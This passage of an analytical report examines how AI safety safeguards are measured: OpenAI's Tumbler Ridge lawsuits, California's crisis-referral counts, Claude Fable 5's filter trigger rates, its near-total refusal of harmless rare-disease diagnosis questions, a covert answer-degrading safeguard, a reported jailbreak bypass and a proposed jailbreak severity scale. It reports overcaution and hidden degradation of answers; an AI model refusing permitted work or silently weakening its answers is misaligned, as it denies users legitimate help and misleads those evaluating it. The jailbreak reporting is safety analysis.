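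The plaintiffs claim that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account believed Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. In *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, Edelson, the Raines' law firm, cites a Wall Street Journal report that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity, that some wanted to call the police and that the company's leaders decided against it. The two versions are consistent if the two employees were among the dozen, but both come from litigants or journalists, and OpenAI hasn't released the internal discussion.

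The filter therefore worked as intended, and a table of outcomes would count this case as a true positive. If Anthropic had handled the same case in the same way, its total of banned accounts would have risen by one, with nothing to distinguish this account from a spammer's. The second account also shows how little a ban may achieve, since the banned person could still return with another account.

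The case is less useful for judging whether OpenAI's threshold was reasonable in general. The public knows about this account because of what its owner did eight months later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other accounts its reviewers banned for violent content without calling the police, or how many of those users hurt anyone. If one in 10,000 of those users did, referring all 10,000 would send the police to 9,999 people who posed no threat, some of whom would be writing fiction or describing their fears. A referral also might not have prevented the shooting, because the police would have needed grounds to act.

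OpenAI has nonetheless changed its criteria. According to O'Leary, it did so several months before the letter, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral. OpenAI says it would have reported the account under the new criteria. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

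O'Leary also promised transparency about OpenAI's reports to the police. A count of referrals would need the same caution as a count of activations, because it would probably rise after the criteria change even if violent users were no more common. The share of referrals that the police considered worth pursuing would be more informative, and the police could supply it without relying on OpenAI's judgement.

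Thirty witnesses, including teachers and students, sued OpenAI in early September 2026, adding to seven earlier suits by victims' families. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province announced its own suit on 21 September (Mall, 2026, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*). By November there were 41 suits in the US federal court in northern California.

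OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia because they concern local policing, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, adds that the company considered the witnesses and records easier to reach there. The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California.

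On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits. It argued that it had no duty to warn the police and that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech, as it does books and video games. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had compared OpenAI to a psychotherapist, who in California may have a duty to protect people a patient threatens. OpenAI answered that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. The judge had not ruled when McIntyre reported on the case the next day.

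The company also wants to prevent the release of thousands of messages between Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT. Privacy is an obvious reason to withhold them, but they are also the main evidence outsiders could use to judge whether the reviewers' decision was defensible.

### From event to outcome

In both cases a warning sign had to pass through several steps before it could do any good. Someone expresses an intention to do harm, a system flags it, a person reviews the flag, the company acts, and the action changes what happens. For cases that depend on human review, a simple model is:

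harm prevented = cases × share flagged × share reviewed × share acted on × share of actions that work

Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous cases. The filter flags 90% of them, staff review half of the flagged cases, the company takes serious action in 20% of the reviewed cases, and half of those actions prevent harm. The company would prevent harm in 45 cases. Improving the filter so that it flags 99% would prevent harm in only four or five more, while doubling the share of reviewed cases in which the company takes serious action would prevent harm in 45 more. The better filter would raise the number of correct flags from 900 to 990, but acting more often would leave it at 900, so a reader who saw only the number of flags would miss the more valuable improvement.

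The published numbers, and those that emerged from the lawsuits, each cover one part of this chain:

| Step | Available number | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Event | OpenAI's weekly shares of users and messages, for distress but not violence | How many are false positives and how many cases it misses |
| Flag | The 377 messages in the Raine complaint | Whether anyone saw the flags |
| Human review | The two or dozen employees in accounts of Tumbler Ridge | How often reviewers decide wrongly |
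| Action | Anthropic's ban totals, OpenAI's fall in undesired responses and its 100 referrals of Adam Raine | Whether the action helped |
| Outcome | The deaths in the two cases | How many people a safeguard protected |

Human review is probably the hardest step to expand. If OpenAI's staff spent five minutes on each of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal intent, they would need 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 people working full time. Many of those users would be false positives. A company therefore has to use automated responses for most cases and reserve reviewers for the ones its system rates most serious. The threshold for sending a case to a reviewer then matters as much as the threshold for flagging it, but readers can't learn the review threshold from a count of flags.

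Automated responses, such as displaying a helpline number, don't go through the review step. They are also the only kind of action that a law now requires companies to count.

### California's count of crisis referrals

California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT seems to qualify, since people use it for company as well as for work, though OpenAI could dispute that.

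An operator must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts that includes referring users who express them to a crisis service such as a helpline. From July 2027 it must also report each year how many referral notices it issued in the previous calendar year. California's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. The first reports are still to come, but the count could mislead because of how it is defined.

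A change in the number of referrals could mean almost anything:

| Cause | Referrals | Are users safer? |
|---|---|---|
| The filter recognises more people in crisis | Rise | Probably |
| More people in crisis use the chatbot | Rise | No |
| The chatbot's replies make distressed users worse | Rise | No |
| The operator repeats the notice after every message | Rise | Hardly |
| The chatbot calms users before they reach a crisis | Fall | Yes |
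| The operator narrows its definition of suicidal thoughts | Fall | No |
| Users learn which words trigger the notice and avoid them | Fall | No |

Under the law, operators report how many notices they send, not how many people receive them. An operator would report 1,000 notices whether it sent one to each of 1,000 users in crisis or 100 to each of ten users and none to the other 990. By OpenAI's count, Adam Raine alone received more than 100 referrals, which would have looked like more than 100 successful interventions in a statewide report.

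Publishing the number of distinct users who received a notice would distinguish those two operators, but the law limits the report to the referral count and a description of the operator's procedures. An operator would have to publish the number of users, or the total number of conversations, somewhere else. The law's requirement to measure suicidal thoughts with evidence-based methods helps, but two operators could meet it with very different thresholds. The law also doesn't provide for an audit of the count, and nobody outside the company can confirm the total, although users can confirm that a notice appeared in their own conversations.

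An operator could easily inflate the number by showing the notice whenever a message contains a word such as "suicide", including in a student's question about *Romeo and Juliet*. It could report a lower number by placing a helpline link permanently at the bottom of the screen and arguing that this isn't a separate notice each time.

The incentives mostly favour a high count. Under the law, people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so failing to refer someone in crisis could be expensive, while an unnecessary notice is only annoying. Operators have good reason to lower their thresholds until the notice appears in many harmless conversations. The count will probably rise as they do, whether or not more people are in crisis.

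## Claude Fable 5: how often its filters fired, by the company's count and by outsiders'

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and said that the model's safety filters fired in less than 5% of sessions. By July, outside researchers had measured a rate of 99% on one set of medical questions. Any paying customer could test the filters because Anthropic's software labels each request it blocks, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can repeat that company's count of users in distress.

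### What the filters covered at launch

Fable 5 is the public version of a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release without extra filters. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some filters switched off, only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. In the launch announcement, Anthropic described filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the app notified the user.

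To show which probably harmless requests fall within the filters' safety margin in cybersecurity, Anthropic later sorted requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
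| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from some blocks in the safety margin |

Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

These categories affect what counts as a false positive. If the filter blocks a request from a customer hired to test a company's defences, the customer would call the block a mistake. Anthropic would count it as correct, because the filter is supposed to block penetration testing whoever asks. Any false positive rate Anthropic publishes will therefore be lower than the rate its professional customers would report.

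The biology filter was even broader. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough, so it set Fable 5 to fall back for most requests about biology and chemistry. It later described the launch setting as blocking almost all biology queries. Anthropic said the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months.

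### Eight medical benchmarks

In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) asked the model 6,845 questions from eight benchmarks and recorded refusals separately from wrong answers.

| Benchmark | Questions | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench (diagnosing rare diseases) | 1,122 | 1,115 | 99.4% |
| PathVQA (tissue images) | 171 | 71 | 41.5% |
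| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% |
| MedQA (US medical licensing exams) | 1,273 | 222 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text (specialist exams) | 2,450 | 305 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, with images | 400 | 32 | 8.0% |
| SLAKE (radiology) | 250 | 0 | 0% |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 179 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 6,845 | 1,945 | 28.4% |

The team gave the same questions to Opus 4.8, the older Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5. None of them refused any RareBench cases, and none refused more than 0.4% of the questions on any other text benchmark. The only notable exception was Opus 4.8, which refused 7% of the SLAKE questions.

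The overall rate of 28.4% depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. RareBench accounted for about a sixth of the questions but more than half of the refusals, and without it the rate would be 14.5%.

Okonkwo and colleagues found the refusals hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the filter, because medical exam questions look nothing like requests to design a virus. But Anthropic had announced that most biology requests would fall back, so it had predicted many of these refusals. The pattern on MedQA fits a filter aimed at biology more than at medicine. The shares the team reports imply that Fable 5 refused about 30% of the basic-science questions and 3% of the clinical ones. Even 30% is far below "almost all", so either Anthropic overstated how much biology it was blocking or it meant a different kind of question.

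The RareBench result is harder to explain. Each prompt listed a case's symptoms and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses. The original wording also told the model to act as a clinical decision system, and Fable 5 refused nearly every case, whatever the disease. When the team removed that instruction, it still refused 1,011 of the 1,115 cases. The team concluded that the type of disease mattered most, since the refusal rate was 99.7% in a collection dominated by inherited metabolic disorders and 48.8% in one with many autoimmune diseases. These rates must come from the prompts without the instruction, because the cases across the collections add up to 1,115 and the refusals to 1,011, although the paper presents them as rates under the original wording.

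The study used only harmless medical questions, so it shows how often the filters blocked legitimate questions but not how many dangerous requests they missed. It ran each question once, so it also can't show how often a second attempt would have succeeded.

### How both figures can be true

The share of sessions in which a filter fires is an average over subjects:

session trigger rate = sum over subjects of (share of sessions × share of those sessions that trigger a filter)

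Anthropic hasn't published the breakdown for its launch figure, but invented numbers show how a very high rate in biology can disappear into a low average:

| Subject of session | Share of sessions | Share that trigger a filter | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 2% | 99% | 1.98% |
| Cybersecurity | 2% | 90% | 1.80% |
| Everything else | 96% | 0.5% | 0.48% |
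| All | 100% | | 4.26% |

Anthropic's launch figure of less than 5% of sessions is compatible with almost any answer to how often filters fire for biologists. Suppose only biology sessions triggered them. If every biology session did, biology could account for up to 5% of all sessions. If biology sessions triggered filters at the study's overall rate of 28.4%, they could account for over 17%.

The figure may also have come from unusual users. Anthropic published it on launch day and called it early data, so the sessions presumably belonged to staff and customers with early access. Later figures would have a different bias, because people adapt to a filter. A biologist whose questions keep getting sent to Opus 4.8 may switch to another model, and Anthropic planned to give some researchers a version without the biology filter. Either change would lower Fable 5's trigger rate even if the filter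 stayed the same.

### Sessions, requests and users

Counting by user, session or request can change the figure even more than the mix of subjects can. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten sessions of 20 requests, and a filter fires in 400 of the 10,000 sessions. Those sessions might belong to a few biologists whose every request triggers the filter, or to many users who each trigger it once.

| | 40 biologists, flagged on every request | 400 users, flagged once each |
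|---|---|---|
| Sessions affected | 4% | 4% |
| Requests flagged | 4% | 0.2% |
| Users affected | 4% | 40% |

A developer could describe the case in the right-hand column as affecting one request in 500 or two users in five. Readers can't tell the two columns apart from the share of sessions, though the columns call for different remedies. The biologists need a separate access programme, and the 400 users need a filter that makes fewer random mistakes.

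The share of sessions affected also depends on session length. If each request had an independent 0.26% chance of triggering a filter, about 5% of 20-request sessions would be affected, but 64% of 400-request sessions would be. An AI agent that works for hours can make hundreds of requests. As agents take over more work, the share of sessions affected could rise steeply without any change in the filter or in what people use the model for.

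Counting flagged requests can also understate how often users get the weaker model. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, the company can send the rest of a conversation directly to the fallback model for about an hour after one fallback. If a filter flags the third of 20 requests, Opus can answer 18 of them even though the filter fired only once.

Commentators have already confused rates per session with rates per request. Zvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the filters fire about 5% of the time on a user's natural set of queries, but Anthropic's 5% was an upper limit on the share of sessions. Okonkwo and colleagues described their rates as well above Anthropic's session average, although they measured rates per benchmark question and all their questions were medical.

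Other testers got rates between these extremes. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collects several from the model's first days:

| Tester or test | Material | Share refused or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Ten tests of economically useful tasks | About 8% of tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% of tasks |
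| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These rates don't contradict each other, because each tester chose different tasks. They also date from before Anthropic withdrew the model in June and brought it back in July with a new cyber filter, so the cybersecurity results describe a filter it no longer uses.

### A refusal that software can count

Outsiders could measure how often the filters fired because, when a filter blocks a request sent through Anthropic's programming interface (API), the response contains a field that gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. A researcher can send thousands of questions and have a program count the refusals, without judging whether a vague answer was a refusal. The response usually also names the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio".

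Okonkwo and colleagues used the refusal field and a search for typical refusal phrases, but they don't list the policy area among the data they recorded, so they couldn't determine whether Anthropic's biology filter had caused the refusals. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide Anthropic published on launch day, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain that the model's own refusals produce the same stop reason as a filter's, and that the policy area identifies which filter fired. If the study had recorded the policy area, a "bio" label on the 1,115 rare-disease cases would have shown that the biology filter caused those refusals.

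The team was also puzzled that Opus 4.8 never took over. The API named Fable 5 as the responding model for all 1,945 refused questions, which seemed to contradict the launch announcement. Anthropic explains in the model's system card, the document that describes its testing and safeguards, that the company's apps fall back automatically, but its main API blocks the request unless the developer has asked for a fallback. According to Bricken and colleagues, the developer has to ask in every call. The study's result is therefore consistent with the documented default and doesn't show that the fallback was broken.

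When a filter fires, an app user gets a somewhat weaker answer, but a developer who has not set up a fallback gets no answer, so the same activation rate affects the two groups differently. Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 93.18% with fallback to Opus 4.8 and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The gap implies that Opus 4.8 answered at least 37% of the questions, so the higher score does not measure Fable 5 alone.

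The switch was harder to spot in Anthropic's apps. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done a task. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* reports that the institute's testing tool, Inspect, now reads the refusal signal and records which model produced each answer.

### The safeguard that users could not see

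Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that the announcement did not mention. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage describing it from the original 319-page system card. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other companies' work on advanced language models, so it targeted requests such as those for designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well. Anthropic weakened the answers through methods that included altering the prompt and steering the model's internal computations, and did not notify the user.

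Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share of answers affected at those organisations could be much higher, depending on how much traffic they sent. If they made up 0.1% of all organisations and each sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would have been weakening about 30% of their answers. If they each sent ten times the average, the share would have been about 3%.

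The reaction was hostile, even among people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, calling the policy "secret sabotage". Within two days Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. In the apps, flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests did, and the API would return a reason for the refusal.

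Anthropic gave its argument for secrecy in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so the safeguard has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. It said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives. Anthropic is right about probing, because the refusal signal that let Okonkwo and colleagues count blocked questions also lets an attacker reword a request until it gets through.

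But an invisible safeguard is nearly impossible to measure from outside. Outsiders have no refusals to count, and the response lists Fable 5 as the model that answered. About three requests in a random sample of 10,000 would be affected, and nobody outside Anthropic could pick them out. A researcher who tested Fable 5 on AI engineering would see it do badly and might conclude that it lacked the skill. Comparing its answers with those of Mythos 5 would be the obvious check, but only vetted organisations had access to that model.

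Secrecy also weakens the developer's own measurements. Users who know that a filter has blocked them can complain, which helps the developer find false positives, but users who get a subtly worse answer don't know there is anything to report. So neither outsiders nor the affected users could challenge the claim of very few false positives.

After the reversal, Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters. Someone comparing trigger counts before and after could have seen an increase and concluded that Anthropic had become more restrictive, without realizing that it had also become more open. The developer guide published at launch listed three policy areas for refusals, while the current documentation lists five, including one for AI development and one for general harms, so a refusal count from June isn't comparable with a later one.

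### The 85% reduction in biology fallbacks

Anthropic announced on 7 August that its retrained biology filter caused about 85% fewer fallbacks. The main text gave that as a single figure for all of its products and left out the number of fallbacks before and after. If the filter had been firing in 2% of sessions, an 85% cut would bring that down to 0.3%, but if it had been firing in only 0.2%, most users would never notice the change.

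A few weeks later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next version, applied the 85% more narrowly, to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose the original filter caused 1,000 biology fallbacks, 700 for harmless elementary or medical questions and 300 for professional research, which Anthropic still sends to a weaker model. Cutting the 700 by 85% would reduce the total by only about 60%. The August and September claims can both be true only if harmless elementary and medical questions made up nearly all the fallbacks, or if the new filter also let through a good deal of research.

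Neither version comes with a miss rate, and without one the figure can't distinguish a better filter from a looser one. Suppose Anthropic tested both filters on 10,000 biology requests, including 100 that it wants to block:

| | Requests flagged | Correctly blocked | Missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch filter | 9,000 | 99 | 1 | 8,901 |
| Better filter | 1,350 | 99 | 1 | 1,251 |
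| Looser filter | 1,350 | 50 | 50 | 1,300 |

Both new filters reduce fallbacks by exactly 85%, but one is as safe as the original and the other misses half of the requests it should catch.

Anthropic's description suggests that the new filter is both more accurate and less cautious. The company says it is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, but its diagram also shows a smaller safety margin, which by the company's own account gives less assurance of catching harmful requests. Anthropic says it verified that the filter would still "generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research. "Generally" could mean 99% or 80% of the time, and for biological weapons that difference matters far more than the inconvenience to students.

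Most of the reduction probably came from harmless questions, because the old filter blocked so many of them. Outsiders could check this by putting the 6,845 medical questions to Fable 5 again. If the 85% reduction applied to them, refusals would fall from 1,945 to about 290. Anthropic now charges for refused biology requests, but at Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text), 1,945 refusals of 500 tokens each would cost only about $10. The test wouldn't measure how often the filter misses dangerous requests, because none of these questions is dangerous.

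Anthropic has published more balanced evidence for its cyber filter. The system card for Fable 5.1 reports both the share of harmful examples that the filter catches and the share of legitimate defensive work that it blocks. The comparison with Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model with a more permissive filter, shows why both figures are necessary. Sonnet 5's filter blocks less defensive coding than Fable 5.1's, but it also misses some requests to find flaws in compiled software, which Anthropic wants to block. This is still a self-assessment, since the company chose the examples and used a language model to label the samples of traffic, but it would reveal a looser filter.

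### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic said that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber filter with Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, than with Fable 5. The same announcement also called this 60% fewer false positives, but interventions include correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. Anthropic acknowledged that part of the reduction came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, so requests to do this, which the old filter blocked on purpose, are no longer violations.

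Interventions per session also differ from the share of sessions affected, the figure Anthropic gave in June. If a filter fires ten times in each of four sessions out of 100, there are 0.4 interventions per session. If it later fires four times in each of those sessions, the average falls by 60%, but the filter still interrupts 4% of sessions. That could happen just because the software retries a blocked request less often. Neither description gives an absolute rate, though Anthropic says the filters on Fable 5.1 are still more likely to fire than those on Opus 5, a less capable model.

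By September Anthropic had also begun charging customers for refusing requests that involved biology, AI development or attempts to extract the model's reasoning, even when the model had produced no output. It justified this by saying it measures low volumes of false positives in those areas. Customers now pay when the filters there block a harmless request, so the number behind "low volumes" would be worth publishing. A low volume also isn't necessarily a low rate, because if people send few harmless requests in an area, a filter can block a large share of them and still make few mistakes.

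The product page for the current version, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, says that many queries about cybersecurity and biology go to less capable models, but it gives no trigger rate. In most of Anthropic's apps, flagged cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8, while flagged biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5. Users therefore lose less capability in a biology fallback in November than they did in June, and malicious users get a more capable model, but a count of fallbacks would not show this difference.

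## The Claude Fable 5 withdrawal: what reports of bypasses and severity scores show

Sending Fable 5 harmless questions can show how often its filters activate, but not how easily an attacker can bypass them. Three days after the model's launch, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw it over a reported bypass. Anthropic, officials and outside experts disagreed about how serious the bypass was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure severity.

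### From Amazon's report to the new filter

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's cyber filters within days of the model's release on 9 June and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

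On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a source at the company. Anthropic refused. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

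Anthropic then sent engineers to Washington. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said the company wanted to prove it had already solved the problem. But the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged its changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more. The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, saw a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

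### How serious the bypass was

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the bypass narrow. It said the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all produced the same demonstration.

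Many security experts took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic gave it to her. She told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to the report, and that the researchers had got the kind of help that defenders need from any AI model. Within two days, over 40 people had signed an open letter led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports their argument that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

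A source familiar with the government's thinking, however, told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access. An administration official said that other companies' models were not national security threats because they had not reached Mythos's level. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* also argued that if people could easily jailbreak the safeguards, Fable could pose risks large enough to prompt government intervention.

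Anthropic and its defenders judged the bypass by what it had produced, which was little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. The government seems to have been more worried about what a bypass of this model might produce next. Anthropic's comparison with eight other models is good evidence for its own judgment but does little to address the government's worry. If a flaw is easy enough for Haiku 4.5 to exploit, Fable 5's success with it can't show whether the same bypass would also have exposed Fable 5's rarer skills. A test on flaws that only Mythos 5 could find would have been more informative, but neither Amazon nor Anthropic has published one.

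They also disagreed about how to classify the code. Anthropic placed the behaviour within its filters' safety margin, but its published categories list exploit development as a high-risk use that it means to block. Moussouris described the scripts as a way to test whether a patch works. Code that triggers a flaw can be used both to develop an exploit and to test a patch, so reading the transcript might not have settled the disagreement.

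The number of bypasses is unclear. Anthropic understood that the government had received one. CyberScoop also mentions a second researcher's claim, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) states that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks, without grading what they obtained. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Anthropic investigated one public claim and rejected it. It found that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. The first finding is plausible because flagged requests can go to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product.

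### "Over 99% of cases"

Anthropic says the new filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that the few remaining answers aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It doesn't say how many attempts it tested or how much they differed. To be 95% confident of a block rate above 99%, it would have needed about 300 attempts if all were blocked, and more if some got through.

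Even a larger test would not have shown how well the filter blocks adapted versions of the technique if every attempt closely resembled the original. Anthropic trained the filter to block this behaviour, so a high score on it is the minimum to expect. Suppose the filter blocks 99.5% of attempts that follow the report, but only 60% of attempts by someone who has adapted the technique to the new filter. Anthropic's claim would be true, but that attacker would still get through two times in five. To estimate the block rate for adapted attempts, Anthropic could have asked testers who had not helped to train the filter to write their own variants, and published those results separately.

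Repeated attempts also make a bypass more likely. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be about 63%. In practice, Anthropic would have many chances to notice someone who triggered a filter 199 times.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. A filter that blocked all code would stop the reported technique every time, so the 99% figure should be reported with a false positive rate.

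CAISI could have supplied the independent evidence, since it tested the filters before and after the change. But it has published little about those tests, and the public knows its verdict mainly through Anthropic, which says CAISI's researchers agree that both the old and the new safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". If that description is fair, it applies both to the filter that led to the model's withdrawal and to the one that allowed its return nearly three weeks later. The official who spoke to Axios gave a less favorable account, saying that CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first changes. Both accounts can be true, because a filter can be strong in general and still fail on the technique that worried the government.

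Another kind of outside test tries many known attacks on successive models. *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, by the security company 0DIN, reports that 130 jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so 11 is a minimum, and the shortened test may explain part of the drop. Even a full test of known attacks would show little about new ones. The article also promotes 0DIN's own scanning tool. Still, the figures cover more than one technique and come from someone other than the developer.

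### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores to find its level.

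| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets and attack types |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort an attack takes once someone knows the jailbreak | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
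| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the jailbreak | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public |

A score of zero for capability gain ends the grading at CJS-0, regardless of the other three scores. Otherwise, the total of the four scores sets a minimum level. Graders can raise it, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. This is a sensible protection against a company explaining away a bad result, but it only works if graders assign the four scores honestly.

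On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would presumably have been rated CJS-0, because eight other models could do the same thing. The dispute with the government would then have been entirely about the first axis. The scale would have made the disagreement easier to state, but resolving it would still have required a test on harder targets.

Graders measure capability gain against the tools available at the time of grading. A jailbreak that lets a model find the Log4Shell flaw gets the lowest grade today, but it would have got a much higher one in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. This moving baseline makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it is a serious problem for tracking safety over time because grades can fall without any improvement in the filters.

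About a week before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic predicted that other companies could release models of the same class with fewer protections within six to 12 months. If they do, a jailbreak that exposed all of Fable 5's cyber skills might be graded critical in 2026 but informational in 2027. A chart of serious jailbreaks would then show improvement even though attackers were better equipped. It would help to publish each grade with the tools used as its baseline, and to regrade old jailbreaks against the new baseline.

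A low grade also doesn't mean the output is harmless. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine". A jailbreak of Fable 5 that gave the same help would get a low grade because that help was already available.

### Who assigns the grade

Anthropic reviews the jailbreaks that researchers submit and proposes to use the grades to decide how quickly to respond, so it would be grading its own failures. The system card for Fable 5.1 shows how much can depend on the grader. Trajectory Labs, a testing company under contract to Anthropic, spent about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests trying to get the model to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It never obtained a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed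 the transcripts and concluded that all 11 consisted of requests its policy permits.

Anthropic may well have been right about each request. But a policy that permits every step towards a harmful result might still be too loose, and a severity grade for jailbreaks can't show that, because no request broke the policy.

In the same document, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. This statement does not cover the four lower severity levels, so it would be true whether Anthropic knew of no jailbreaks or of 30 rated high. Anthropic describes a critical jailbreak as one that is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that gives attackers a large advantage. The statement therefore does not rule out a universal jailbreak, since one that a single expert team kept secret would lose points for discoverability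 and might not qualify as critical.

A company could lower its grades in several ways without improving its filters:

- It could compare the jailbroken model with an unusually strong set of existing tools, including its own older models.
- It could grade a broad technique as several narrow ones, which would reduce the score for breadth.
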